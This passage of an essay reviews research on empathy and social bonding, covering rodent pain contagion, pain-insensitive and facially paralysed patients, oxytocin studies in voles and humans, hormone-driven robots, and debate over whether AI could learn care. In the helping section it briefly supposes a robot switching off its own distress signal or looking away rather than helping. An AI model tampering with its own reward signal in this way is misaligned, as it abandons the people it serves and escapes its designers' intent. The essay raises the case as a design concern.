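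The drug silenced every cell in the area, so the experiment does not show that the mirror neurons themselves were responsible. Freezing also does not show that a rat cares. Carrillo and colleagues call it emotional contagion rather than empathy, which would require the observer to understand that the pain belongs to another animal. But the reaction is apparently more than copying. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* (2023) notes that observers do not imitate a shocked rat's jumping, and their freezing does not match the shocked rat's moment by moment.

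The rats had all received shocks a few weeks earlier, because rats that have never been shocked react little when another rat is shocked. Carrillo and colleagues suspect that a rat in pain hears itself squeak and jump, and its brain learns to connect those sounds with the pain. Another rat's squeaks can then activate the same cells as its own pain. A machine could in principle learn a similar connection by recording what its own damage looks and sounds like, but it would first need a meaningful damage signal.

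### People born unable to feel pain

The few people with congenital insensitivity to pain can break a bone or burn a hand without feeling pain. If mirroring reactivates remembered pain, these people have none to reactivate, which makes them the closest human comparison to a machine without pain.

Danziger and colleagues (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared such patients with other people. The patients gave normal ratings to painful situations described in words, and were about as likely as anyone else to see pain in a facial expression. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which the victim neither showed nor voiced any pain, they gave lower and more variable ratings and had weaker unpleasant reactions.

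The patients' estimates of pain varied greatly, and those with more emotional empathy, a general tendency to respond to others' feelings, gave higher estimates. The comparison group showed no such relationship, perhaps because people who have felt pain themselves can judge an injury without much empathy. Danziger and colleagues concluded that a person without a normal experience of pain can still recognise and empathise with another's pain, but may badly underestimate it when emotional cues are missing.

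In 2009, Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron used brain scans to study how the patients managed this. The review *Walking a fine line* reports that the anterior insula and the middle part of the cingulate cortex responded to observed pain in both the patients and the comparison group. Among the patients, but not the comparison group, those with higher empathy scores also showed more activity in regions along the middle of the brain that help people take another's perspective. According to The Psychologist, the researchers thought the patients might be using these regions to make up for sensations they could not simulate.

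This finding is a problem for the simplest reading of the partners experiment. If the anterior insula responds to observed pain in people who have never felt any, its activity in people who do feel pain does not show that they are reusing their own pain. The region may respond to anything important or distressing. The patients may also infer that someone is suffering, and that conclusion may then activate the insula. Their brains may also have developed differently because of the condition.

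*Pain suffering and the self* (2024) describes research in which people born without a limb saw images of pain in the body part they lacked, and the images still activated their anterior insula. It argues that thinking about another's pain can cause distress even when the observer has no matching bodily sensation to draw on.

More pain does not reliably make people more empathic. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025), people with complete spinal injuries scored lower than healthy people on empathic concern and perspective taking, and chronic pain made them less inclined to react helpfully. A serious injury changes much else in a person's life, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the lost bodily signals. Still, the results make it less plausible that giving a machine pain would automatically make it kind.

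The findings about judging pain are fairly encouraging for machines. An AI that has learned from descriptions and pictures has the kinds of cues that the patients used successfully, and it would be most likely to fail where they did. Suppose a care robot sees a car door close on an old man's fingers, and he is too embarrassed to cry out. Someone who has caught their own fingers in a door would probably wince anyway, but the robot would need to have learned how much such an accident hurts.

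The findings about feeling are harder to apply to AI. People with congenital insensitivity to pain still get hungry, tired and frightened, they can grieve, and they grew up among people who looked after them. When they see someone suffer, they can draw on many bad experiences other than physical pain. They show that people can empathize without one bodily feeling, but a present-day language model may lack all of them. A designer could reasonably conclude that a machine does not need an exact copy of pain. It remains an open question whether the machine needs some other state that can be good or bad for it.

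### People who cannot move their faces

When someone sees a happy or angry face, the matching muscles in their own face begin to move slightly within about 300 to 400 milliseconds, according to Japee's 2024 review, *On the Role of Sensorimotor Experience in Facial Expression Perception*. Motor simulation theory holds that this imitation, or the brain activity behind it, helps the observer recognise the emotion. This claim is one of the main points in researchers' dispute over how important mirror neurons and similar systems are.

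Critics of the theory accept that seeing an expression activates parts of the motor system, which controls movement. But Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020) argue in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* that this activity may come after recognition, as a reaction to the identified emotion. Experiments that interfere with the motor system can impair recognition, but the interference may spread to the visual areas connected to it. Even if the motor system does influence recognition, that would not make it necessary, just as seeing a speaker's lips affects what people hear but isn't needed to understand speech on the telephone.

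Möbius syndrome, a rare condition that usually paralyses the face from birth, allows a more direct test. Vannuscorps and colleagues gave 11 people with the syndrome five difficult tests of expression recognition. Two performed normally on all five, although they could make only a few very small facial movements. This suggests that people can recognise an expression without motor simulation of the whole expression.

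Two out of 11 is stronger support than it may sound, because the standard was strict. To count as normal, a person had to score no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the average of 25 highly educated young adults. If scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of such adults would fail any one test. If the tests were also independent, only about a third would pass all five. The syndrome often affects vision and other abilities too, so it is hard to tell whether the paralysis caused a low score.

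Other studies have found subtler difficulties. In an experiment by Japee's group, people with Möbius syndrome needed a stronger expression to detect happiness or fear in a face. They had no such trouble reading emotion from body movements, and they could match faces by identity.

In *Facial palsy reveals the sensorimotor contribution to facial-emotion recognition*, Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these results. They tested 15 people with Möbius syndrome and 19 whose faces became paralysed later in life. On average, neither group was significantly worse at recognising expressions than similar people without paralysis. But within the Möbius group, people who could move their faces more were better at recognising both clear and ambiguous expressions, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.64. Among people with later paralysis, facial mobility clearly predicted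 performance only on ambiguous expressions.

Sessa and colleagues propose that people first try to match a face to visual patterns they have learned, and use their own motor system when the match is uncertain. Moving one's own face early in life would help sharpen those patterns. A person who loses facial movement as an adult would therefore keep good patterns for clear expressions, while a person paralysed from birth might have less precise ones. This explanation fits the data, but it rests on correlations in small groups. The paralysed groups also did no worse on average, which Sessa and colleagues attribute to the test faces being clear enough to recognise mostly by sight.

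All these tests measure how well people recognise emotion, which is part of cognitive empathy. They give no reason to think that an AI that has seen enough examples needs a movable face to tell a smile from a grimace. They are much weaker evidence on whether a person with a paralysed face feels another's emotion less strongly. *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation* found weaker automatic bodily responses during emotion processing, so the body's reaction may change even when recognition is largely intact.

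### Helping or leaving

Mirrored pain can cause personal distress as well as concern. Helping and leaving both relieve that distress, so helping alone does not show whether a person was motivated by distress or concern.

In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues found a way to separate the motives. In their first experiment, 44 female students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. They were actually watching a recording of an actress. After two of ten rounds, Elaine was visibly suffering, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

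If they refused, half of the students could leave without watching any more, while the others would have to watch the remaining rounds. Batson and colleagues reasoned that a student who mainly wanted to relieve her own distress would leave if she could, but one who wanted Elaine's suffering to stop would gain nothing by leaving, because the shocks would continue without her. To vary the students' concern, the researchers told some of them that Elaine's values and interests were very similar to their own, and told the others that hers were very different.

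Among students who thought Elaine was different from them, 64% offered to swap places when escape was difficult and 18% when it was easy. Among those who thought she was similar to them, 82% offered when escape was difficult and 91% when it was easy. In a second experiment, the researchers used a supposed side effect of a pill to lead some students to interpret their feelings mainly as distress and others mainly as concern. Three quarters of the distressed students helped when escape was difficult, and a third when it was easy. Most of the concerned students helped even when escape was easy.

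These experiments do not prove that the concerned students were selfless, because a student who liked Elaine may have helped to avoid feeling guilty about leaving. But they do show that an observer can be upset by another's pain and still leave without helping. A robot rewarded only for reducing its own mirrored distress could help the injured person, but it could also turn its camera away or, if it had access to its own software, switch off the distress signal.

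## Attachment and the chemistry of social bonds

People find it harder to walk away from their own crying child than from a stranger's. Attachment, a lasting bond with a particular individual, affects whether an onlooker upset by someone's pain will stay and help. Most of the detailed evidence on how bonds work comes from rodents, especially from studies of how they care for their young. Numan (2016) suggests in *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love* that the circuits for maternal care may have been the basis for other bonds, including those between mates.

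### How a rat becomes a mother

In most mammals, a female that has never given birth avoids or rejects infants. By the time she gives birth, she is strongly attracted to them. Numan's model of this change has four steps:

1. At the end of pregnancy, the hormones estradiol and prolactin reach the brain through the blood, and the brain releases oxytocin. All three act on the medial preoptic area, a small part of the hypothalamus, and make it responsive to infants.
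2. When the mother meets her pups, signals from them activate this area. It inhibits the circuits that would make her avoid them.
3. It also stimulates cells in the midbrain that release dopamine into the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system.
4. The nucleus accumbens normally holds back a neighbouring region, the ventral pallidum. Dopamine quiets the nucleus accumbens, so the ventral pallidum can respond to signals about the pups that arrive from the amygdala. Its output makes the mother approach and look after them.

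If the medial preoptic area cannot influence the dopamine cells, the mother loses interest in her pups. She needs the hormones to start caring for them, but after enough time with them she continues without the hormones, probably because the connections between her amygdala and ventral pallidum have grown stronger. Oxytocin still has some effect at this stage, such as making rat mothers lick their pups more.

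Some animals can learn to care for young without having been pregnant. The neuroscientist Bianca Marlin and her colleagues gave oxytocin to virgin female mice, which normally ignore crying pups or sometimes eat them. Marlin told Gibbens (2018), in *Is Maternal Instinct Only for Moms?*, that the females stopped eating pups and learned to retrieve them within 12 hours, while males took three to five days. Cells in the females' auditory brain areas also began to respond to the cries more like a mother's. Human caregiving depends even less on hormones. Numan notes that women who have never been pregnant adopt children and become devoted to them, and suspects that the experience of caring for a child strengthens their motivation over time.

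Species also differ in whether a mother is attached to infants in general or only to her own. Newborn rats cannot leave the nest, so a rat mother rarely meets another's pups, and she will look after any pups that experimenters give her. Lambs can walk soon after birth and mix with the flock, but a ewe quickly learns the smell of her own lamb and then rejects all others.

### Switching between attack and care

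Virgin male mice usually attack pups. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard tested males at different times after mating and found that they still attacked pups at 10 to 12 days. At 17 to 20 days, just before their own pups were due, none attacked and half cared for pups. By 25 to 27 days, all of them cared for pups. *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour* (Wu, Autry and colleagues, 2014) reports these results and traces the change to these neurons.

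Virgin male mice already have the circuits for care. When the researchers bred males with a faulty vomeronasal organ, which detects chemical signals from other animals, the males attacked pups much less and many looked after them. The researchers then found that caring for pups activated a group of cells in the medial preoptic area that produce the signalling molecule galanin. They gave six virgin males a gene that made these cells respond to light, and switched on a light in the brain whenever a male touched a pup with his snout. Without the light, the males attacked in 18 of 19 trials. The light prevented an attack in 16 of 18 trials, and the males often groomed the pup instead.

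Wu and colleagues also destroyed galanin cells in other mice. Of 14 mated males that lost more than half of these cells, only two cared for pups, compared with nine of 12 males in the control group. Many virgin females that lost the cells attacked pups. Mothers and mated males that lost them often failed to care for pups but did not attack.

Autry, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*, studied another group of cells in the hypothalamus, which became active when virgin males attacked pups but not when mice fought adults or caught prey. When the researchers silenced these cells in eight virgin males, attacks on pups fell and remained low the next day. The males still fought adult intruders, and they did not become more caring, so preventing harm and producing care were separate tasks in these mice.

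Stimulating the same cells made virgin females retrieve fewer pups, but only if the researchers did it in the females' first session with pups. Females that first met pups without stimulation cared for them and kept doing so in every later session, even during stimulation, so a single experience of caring apparently outweighed its effect.

A flash of light can therefore produce, at least briefly, the change that normally follows mating and three weeks of waiting. This is some of the best evidence that an artificial signal could replace a natural one. But the light worked because the male's brain already contained the rest of the system for parenting, which an engineer would also have to reproduce for the signal to have any effect. *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (Kohl, Babayan and colleagues, 2018) describes the galanin cells as coordinating the movements,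 motivation, hormones and social behaviour involved in parenting.

### What oxytocin does in a circuit

Oxytocin is a neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how whole circuits respond and learn. It is also a hormone that makes the womb contract and triggers the release of milk. Its effects on social behaviour serve several computational functions, which a machine might perform in other ways.

A small model helps to separate them. Suppose an animal stores a value $v_j$ for each individual $j$ it knows, and responds to that individual with strength $g\,v_j$. After each meeting, it updates the value by the rule

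$$v_j \leftarrow v_j + \alpha\,(r - v_j),$$

where $r$ is how rewarding the contact was and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate.

- Raising $g$ is a gain control. The animal responds more strongly to everyone it already values, and the effect ends when the chemical is gone.
- Raising $\alpha$ makes bonds form faster. If $r$ is 1 and the value starts at 0, it passes 0.9 after four meetings when $\alpha$ is 0.5, but only after 22 meetings when $\alpha$ is 0.1. Both animals end up equally attached.
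- Raising $r$ makes contact more rewarding, so the final bond is stronger.
- A change of mode alters what the animal does with the signal. The same pup can prompt a male mouse to bite or to groom. Byrnes's proposal includes a comparable setting that treats another person as a friend or an enemy.

Oxytocin probably does more than one of these jobs, depending on where it acts. The change in how virgin mice heard pups' cries looks like gain control, though learning may have contributed. The review *Interactions of Oxytocin and Dopamine* cites an experiment in which stimulating oxytocin nerve endings near the midbrain's dopamine cells made mice more social and inhibiting them made mice less social, which suggests an effect on reward. The review also notes that mice without oxytocin or its receptor may fail to recognise other mice. Mice with that deficit could not store a separate value for each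 companion.

### Voles that bond without the receptor

Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together. Studies of them were the main evidence for the popular idea that oxytocin is the chemical of love. The review *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes experiments in which infusing oxytocin into a female's brain made her prefer a particular male to a stranger, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented the preference.

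In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested whether bonding depends on the receptor by using gene editing to create three separate lines of voles born without it. They housed each animal with a normal mate for a week, then let it move freely for three hours between its mate and a stranger, both tethered. Males and females from all three lines spent more time huddling with their mates than with the strangers. They also spent as much time with their pups as normal parents did.

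The missing receptor did affect nursing. Mothers without it raised fewer pups per litter, and the pups weighed less at weaning, probably because the mothers released less milk. When mouse mothers lack the receptor, none of their pups survive beyond the day of birth.

Later work from the same group, Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, found a subtler effect on bonding. Normal females preferred their mates after six hours together, and normal males after five days. Voles without the receptor showed no preference at those points but did after more time. In the model above, this looks like a lower learning rate. But even after bonding, voles of both sexes without the receptor were friendlier than normal voles to a stranger they met alone, which a lower learning rate would not explain. Sharma and colleagues conclude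 that preferring a partner and rejecting strangers are separate parts of a bond, and that once a bond has formed, the receptor matters more for rejecting strangers.

The delay in females is uncertain. A more recent study, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026), found that females without the receptor already preferred their mates after six hours. Males differed more from one another. After five days, all ten normal males preferred their mates. Of nine males without the receptor, five preferred their mates and three strongly preferred the stranger. The nucleus accumbens responded about equally to both females in those three, but more to the mate in the five that preferred their mates. Three animals are too few to say much about why some males bonded and others did not.

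It remains unclear why blocking the receptor in adults prevents bonding when being born without it does not. Berendzen and colleagues suggest that the drugs may also affect other receptors. Alternatively, a brain that develops without the receptor may support bonding through another mechanism, possibly involving vasopressin, a closely related hormone. *The Oxytocin–Vasopressin Pathway in the Context of Love and Fear* notes that many of oxytocin's social effects seem to pass through vasopressin receptors. Berendzen and colleagues saw no rise in either hormone in their voles, but they could not rule out smaller changes.

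### Friends and strangers

Prairie voles also form lasting preferences for companions of the same sex. Alexis Black, Annaliese Beery and colleagues studied these friendships in voles without the receptor. According to Sanders's UC Berkeley article on the work, normal voles preferred a companion to a stranger after about 24 hours together, while voles without the receptor showed no preference at that point and took up to a week to form one.

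The researchers then placed voles and their established companions among other voles in an enclosure of connected rooms. Normal voles stayed near their companions at first and mixed with strangers later. Voles without the receptor mixed with strangers immediately. In a third test, females could press a lever to reach another vole. Normal females usually worked harder for a companion than for a stranger, whether the companion was a friend or a mate. Females without the receptor still worked harder for a mate, but not for a friend.

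Voles without the oxytocin receptor were also less aggressive towards strangers and less inclined to avoid them. Beery concludes that oxytocin affects whom a vole is social with more than how social it is. *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships* complicates that conclusion by reporting that these voles also found social contact in general less rewarding. They released less oxytocin in the nucleus accumbens too, which is evidence against the idea that extra oxytocin made up for the missing receptor. But the team measured this release in electrically stimulated brain tissue, and Zoe Donaldson, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, pointed out in The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* that nobody knows whether the same happens when voles meet.

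Oxytocin may have opposite effects in different parts of the brain. The Transmitter mentions unpublished work from Beery's laboratory in which oxytocin injected into the amygdala of meadow voles, a related species, made them less likely to snub strangers. If this holds up, a single "oxytocin" parameter in an AI could not reproduce what the hormone does.

### Shared fear and first aid

The vole experiments tested bonding, but an animal that can bond without oxytocin might still need it to react to another's distress. Akinrinade and colleagues tested this in *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish* (2023). A normal zebrafish that sees other fish in distress starts to behave as they do. Fish that lacked either oxytocin or its receptors did not, and giving oxytocin to those that lacked only the hormone restored the reaction. These fish had grown up without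 oxytocin, so its absence during development had not permanently removed the ability.

This is much stronger evidence that oxytocin is necessary than the vole studies provide, but the behaviour is simpler. Like the rats that froze, a fish that copies its neighbours' alarm need not care about them. It may be escaping a predator it has not seen.

Mice sometimes seem to help an unconscious companion. In *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (2025), Sun, Zhang and colleagues placed mice with a companion under anaesthetic. The mice sniffed and groomed it, then began to bite its mouth and pull its tongue. This helped open the airway, and the companion recovered sooner. The mice did this more for familiar companions and stopped once the other mouse began to move. They did it much less when the researchers interfered with oxytocin signalling.

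An unconscious mouse does not squeak or struggle, so the other mice were not copying its feelings in any obvious way. They may have been trying to help, or they may have found an unresponsive companion strange and tried more and more forcefully to get a reaction. Both explanations fit the fact that they stopped when the companion moved. Their stronger reaction to familiar mice at least shows that a social bond can affect behaviour that benefits another animal.

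### Nasal sprays, trust and autism

Researchers studying oxytocin in humans have mostly given it as a nasal spray. The most famous result comes from Kosfeld and colleagues' *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005). Men played a game in which an investor could send money to a stranger. The experimenters tripled the money, and the stranger decided how much to return. Of the 29 investors who had taken oxytocin, 13 sent everything they had, compared with six of the 29 who had taken a placebo.

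Seven more investors out of 29 is a large difference, but the groups were small. In *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (2020), Declerck and colleagues, including Ernst Fehr from the original team, repeated the experiment with 677 people. They fixed their main analysis in advance and found no effect under conditions like the original's. Further analyses suggested a possible effect in people who tend not to trust others, when the game involved no social contact, but the team said this would need a new test.

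Results for autism have been similarly disappointing. Sikich and colleagues gave oxytocin or placebo sprays to 290 autistic children and teenagers for 24 weeks, and published the results in *Intranasal Oxytocin in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2021). Scores on a scale of social withdrawal fell by 3.7 points with oxytocin and 3.5 with the placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.5 points in oxytocin's favour to 1.0 against it, so a large average benefit on this scale is unlikely.

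Berendzen and colleagues describe the clinical trials as mixed overall. One reason may be the spray itself. Johnson, Zweig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* that oxytocin breaks down quickly, enters the brain poorly and also acts on other receptors. Another possible reason is small samples. Walum, Waldman and Young estimated in 2016 that a typical study of healthy volunteers had about a 16% chance of detecting an effect of the average reported size. Studies with so little power miss most real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they detect.

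Oxytocin may also favour some people at others' expense. In *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), De Dreu and colleagues gave Dutch men oxytocin or a placebo in five experiments. Some experiments posed moral dilemmas in which the men could sacrifice one person to save five others. That person had either a typical Dutch name or, depending on the experiment, a German or Arab one. After taking oxytocin, the men were more reluctant to sacrifice a man with a Dutch name than one with a foreign name. The other experiments measured attitudes, for example by timing how quickly the men linked positive words with Dutch names. Overall, oxytocin mainly increased favouritism towards the men's own group, and there was weaker evidence that it made them think worse of outsiders.

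These experiments used the same kind of spray as the trust study, with far smaller samples than the failed replication, so they are not strong evidence on their own. The vole results make the general idea more plausible, since voles without the receptor were less hostile to strangers. Neither finding fits the view that oxytocin promotes kindness in general. Even if an engineer could copy oxytocin's role exactly, the resulting machine might be devoted to its owner and indifferent to other people.

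### Robots with artificial hormones

Engineers have already given robots simple versions of hormones. Each is a number that rises in some circumstances and fades over time. While it is high, it changes how strongly the robot responds to what it senses.

The computer scientist Lola Cañamero has worked on such robots for more than two decades. Avila-García and Cañamero described an early design in *Using Hormonal Feedback to Modulate Action Selection in a Competitive Scenario* (2004). Their robot had to keep internal variables within a safe range while another robot competed for the same resources. An artificial hormone changed how the robot weighed what it sensed, so the same control program could work in both quiet and competitive conditions. The researchers judged the design by how well the robot sustained itself.

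Lones, Lewis and Cañamero later added a kind of development in *A Hormone-Driven Epigenetic Mechanism for Adaptation in Autonomous Robots* (2018). The amount of each hormone also changed their wheeled robot's sensitivity to it, so early experience shaped later reactions. They tested the robot in six environments, and it developed a different way of behaving to suit each one.

In *The Long-Term Efficacy of "Social Buffering" in Artificial Social Agents*, Khan and Cañamero (2022) used simulated hormones to model social bonds in a small society of agents that had to survive in difficult conditions. Some of the agents were bonded with one another. One hormone represented cortisol, which rises with stress, and another represented oxytocin, which friendly contact released and which reduced stress. Support from a bonded partner could help agents regulate their stress, but whether it helped in the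 long run depended on the partners' early interactions and on how hard the environment was.

These projects show that a few numbers can serve some of the functions of hormones, including gain control and slow adaptation to experience. But they mostly measured how well the agents looked after themselves. Khan and Cañamero's agents benefited from having partners, which gave them a reason to keep a partner but does not show that they cared about the partner. None of the three studies tested whether an agent would protect a person if doing so left the agent much worse off.

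### What could replace the chemistry

Several findings suggest that an engineer could replace oxytocin with something else. Most voles without the oxytocin receptor still bond with their mates. Light can stop a male mouse from attacking a pup and make him groom it. Mothers with enough experience no longer need the hormones of pregnancy to care for young, and people become attached to adopted children without having been pregnant. In each case, care can begin or continue without its usual chemical trigger. This supports Hinton's maternal proposal against the philosopher Paul Thagard's reply that such care needs a living body.

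But these substitutes all work inside a living animal whose brain evolved to bond. When a vole grows up without the oxytocin receptor, what takes over is probably another part of the same chemical system or a circuit that developed differently. Nobody designed the replacement. The vole results therefore show only that one molecule is dispensable, not that all of the chemistry is.

Deleting a receptor from birth removes a signal and also changes how the brain develops, which makes it harder to isolate what the receptor does. Sharma and colleagues found that voles without the receptor had different patterns of gene activity in the nucleus accumbens, including in genes involved in brain development, and that their hypothalamus produced oxytocin differently. As Donaldson put it in The Transmitter, findings from such animals need "a pinch of salt".

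Oxytocin also ties social behaviour to the body through birth and nursing. It helps a mother rat's brain respond to her pups and also releases her milk, so she becomes attentive and able to feed them at the same time. A machine does not need to coordinate the two. Its designers could schedule care by other means, but they would have to decide when it should begin and whom it should cover. In rats and sheep, evolution determined both according to where the young were likely to be.

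For most purposes, engineers would probably do better to copy the rat's general attraction to young than the ewe's bond with one lamb. A care robot in a hospital should respond to any patient who falls, including one it has never met. It would still need to learn about individuals, because one patient may want company when another wants to be left alone. Animals often come to prefer the individuals they get to know, but a machine could keep a detailed record of each person's needs while giving everyone's welfare the same weight.

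Giving everyone equal weight creates a problem if the robot learns care the way animals do. A vole's preference for its partner keeps it coming back, and a parent's preference for their own child keeps them awake at night. Designers who removed this preference would need something else to make the robot persist with a patient who was difficult, ungrateful or slow to recover. They would also have to protect whatever setting determines who counts as a patient, because having the circuits for care isn't enough. Virgin male mice have those circuits but are dangerous to pups because other cells control their behavior.

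## Whether concern follows from understanding others

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, defends a version of the idea that a mind that understands others well comes to care about them as a side effect, in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). Byrnes disputes it in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Engineers would have much less to build if Millidge is right, because an AI might acquire some concern for people without anyone designing it in. If Byrnes is right, they will have to add a source of concern and stop later learning from removing it.

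### How reward could spill over

A brain can represent an enormous number of situations, but the body supplies only a few simple reward signals, such as pain or the taste of food. No animal lives long enough to try everything. Millidge argues that the brain therefore learns a reward model, which estimates how good or bad a new situation would be from those the animal has already experienced. Planning depends on these estimates because a plan involves situations that have not happened yet.

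The brain stores each situation as a pattern of activity, or code, and similar situations get similar codes. A brain that learned unrelated concepts for its own pain and other people's would need at least twice as much storage and experience. So the code for "I am in pain" is close to the code for "she is in pain". The reward model has learned that the first is bad and, because it generalises smoothly, treats the second as bad too. This gives an onlooker a motive to end her pain, even though the onlooker has only ever received their own rewards.

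On this account, cells that respond both to one's own pain and to someone else's require no special explanation, because they represent pain in general, much as other cells respond to a cup wherever it appears in view. Millidge thinks that wincing comes from a second learned system, which predicts when the body will need a reflex and makes the same kind of mistake.

Millidge draws several predictions from this. People should feel more empathy for those who resemble them, and he cites evidence that human empathy for other species declines with evolutionary distance. Empathy should also come in degrees, because two codes can be more or less alike. A more capable brain or AI should tend to have wider empathy, but he adds that it might also draw finer distinctions, which makes this prediction hard to test.

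The argument does not apply to every intelligent agent. AIXI, a theoretical agent that can calculate the value of any situation exactly, does not need to estimate rewards. It could model a person's mind perfectly and still be indifferent to the person's distress.

### Tofu and feta

Byrnes replies with an analogy to tofu and feta, which look alike and are both eaten with a fork. A child who loves tofu might be pleased to see feta for the first time, but will start to form a separate opinion of it after one bite. Adults do not end up liking feta just because they like tofu.

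Watching a friend, Ahmed, eat tofu has something in common with eating it, but it doesn't fill the watcher's stomach. If the reward model predicts a reward when Ahmed eats, no reward arrives, and the error corrects the model.

A small numerical example shows how. Suppose a learner predicts reward by adding up weights: $w$ for tofu being eaten, $u$ if the learner is the one eating, and $v$ if someone else is. The predictions are

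$$V_{\text{self}} = w + u, \qquad V_{\text{other}} = w + v.$$

The learner gets a reward of 1 when it eats and 0 when Ahmed eats. After each meal, every weight involved changes by $0.2\,(r - V)$, where $r$ is the actual reward. Before the learner sees anyone else eat, its own meals bring $w$ and $u$ to 0.5 each, and $v$ is 0. When Ahmed first eats, the learner therefore predicts a reward of 0.5. It gets 0, so $w$ and $v$ each fall by 0.1. The learner's next meal raises $w$ slightly. The table shows what happens if they keep taking turns.

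| Ahmed's meal | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the learner predicts for itself | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

In the long run, $w$ settles at 1/3, $u$ at 2/3 and $v$ at −1/3. The shared concept of eating tofu keeps its positive weight, and the learner can still use the concept to understand what Ahmed is doing. But the negative weight for "someone else" cancels the positive one, so the learner assigns no value to Ahmed's meal.

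*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?*, a speculative essay closer to Millidge's position, compares predictions of one's own and others' happiness to two programs writing to the same memory address. On this account, another's happiness becomes one's own unless a flag blocks it. In the example, $v$ acts as that flag, and ordinary learning sets it within a few meals.

Byrnes and Millidge agree about the shared concepts. Byrnes expects the overlap in meaning to last and thinks evolution may have used it to build social instincts, but he denies that this overlap can motivate anyone for long without another mechanism. Since adults do have empathy, he infers that something in the brain protects it from correction. In the comments on Millidge's essay, he suggested that the brain might detect when a feeling comes from thinking about someone else and withhold the error signal.

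In his reply, Millidge partly agrees with Byrnes. He notes that people often become less sensitive to others' experiences after seeing many of them. He suggests that where empathy lasts, the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and supply a real reward or punishment accordingly. Social emotions would then develop from the spillover. Byrnes asked exactly how such a check would work and has since proposed his own circuit.

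### What might keep the feeling alive

Jan Kulveit, commenting on Byrnes's essay, argues that other people are hard to predict, that one's own brain is the best available simulator of a human, and that running the simulation activates some of one's own feelings. Byrnes accepts this but doubts that the feelings would guide action. Someone who loves tofu and hates feta can use their experience with tofu to work out how to pick up feta with a fork, and still not want the feta. Another commenter's example suggests that simulating a feeling doesn't determine how one reacts to it. The commenter describes coming from behind in a strategy game, vividly imagining the opponent's dismay, and smiling.

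A better defence of Millidge starts from the environment people learn in. In a very social species whose young cannot survive alone, others' well-being often predicts one's own. A contented parent, for example, may be more likely to feed a child. In the numerical example, if Ahmed shares his tofu on three days out of ten, the value of his meals settles at around 0.3 instead of 0, without any special circuit for empathy.

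But if he stops sharing, the value falls towards zero again. Byrnes compares this to driving. As a child he was not allowed to drive, and driving would have been dangerous, but he started once he was old enough. Likewise, a child who was kind to his parents because he depended on them should lose interest in their welfare once he can support himself. Byrnes distinguishes this self-interested kindness from an innate drive that makes another's happiness rewarding in itself. Only the innate drive would stop a person from betraying others when doing so became advantageous.

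Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thinks learned kindness can be more durable than that. In a society with working laws, people rarely gain from hurting others, and over time they come to see it as morally wrong as well as unwise. The moral principle can then survive a change in incentives. Byrnes replies that most useful habits never become moral principles. People who normally use a bookmark, for example, feel no guilt about going without one when a book is fragile. He takes the fact that people treat social norms differently as evidence of an innate drive to follow norms that their friends and role models admire. Barnett suggests that people treat a rule as moral when others have taught it to them in moral terms, and that sincere principles make a person easier to trust. That may explain why such principles are useful, but it leaves open whether a mind without human social drives would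 adopt them.

Reflexes may be an exception to Byrnes's argument. If a flash at the edge of one's vision is followed by a blow to the stomach 2% of the time, tensing at every flash is still worthwhile, because 50 needless flinches do less harm than one serious injury. He suggests that the brain therefore learns only slowly from false alarms. This slow learning could explain why the onlooker in the kitchen keeps pulling back a hand, but not why the onlooker turns on the tap.

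### Which animals help

Millidge expects some empathy in almost all mammals and in birds, because they share the kind of brain he describes. He mentions elephants and dolphins caring for sick companions, including unrelated ones, and apes and crows comforting the losers of fights. Some of these reports are anecdotal. A commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that territorial mammals and most other animals show no general empathy.

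Much of the experimental evidence comes from rats. In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) placed a rat in an arena where its cagemate was shut in a tube that opened only from the outside. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door and kept doing so. Only five of 40 did this in the control conditions, where the tube was empty or held a toy. When a second tube held five chocolate chips, rats opened both tubes about equally fast and left an average of 1.5 chips for the cagemate.

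To test whether rats just wanted company, the researchers changed the arena so that the freed rat came out into a separate area. Nine rats that had learned to open the door in the original arena kept freeing their cagemates for about four weeks. When the tube was empty, the same rats eventually stopped opening it.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that rats act to end distress, but allow that the distress may be the rats' own. The free rat could not leave the arena, so the experiment cannot separate concern from personal distress as Batson's did. *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019) confirmed that rats open the door faster and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube, but noted that researchers still disagree about whether the motive is empathy or social contact. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributes similar behaviour in mice to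 their interest in the tube.

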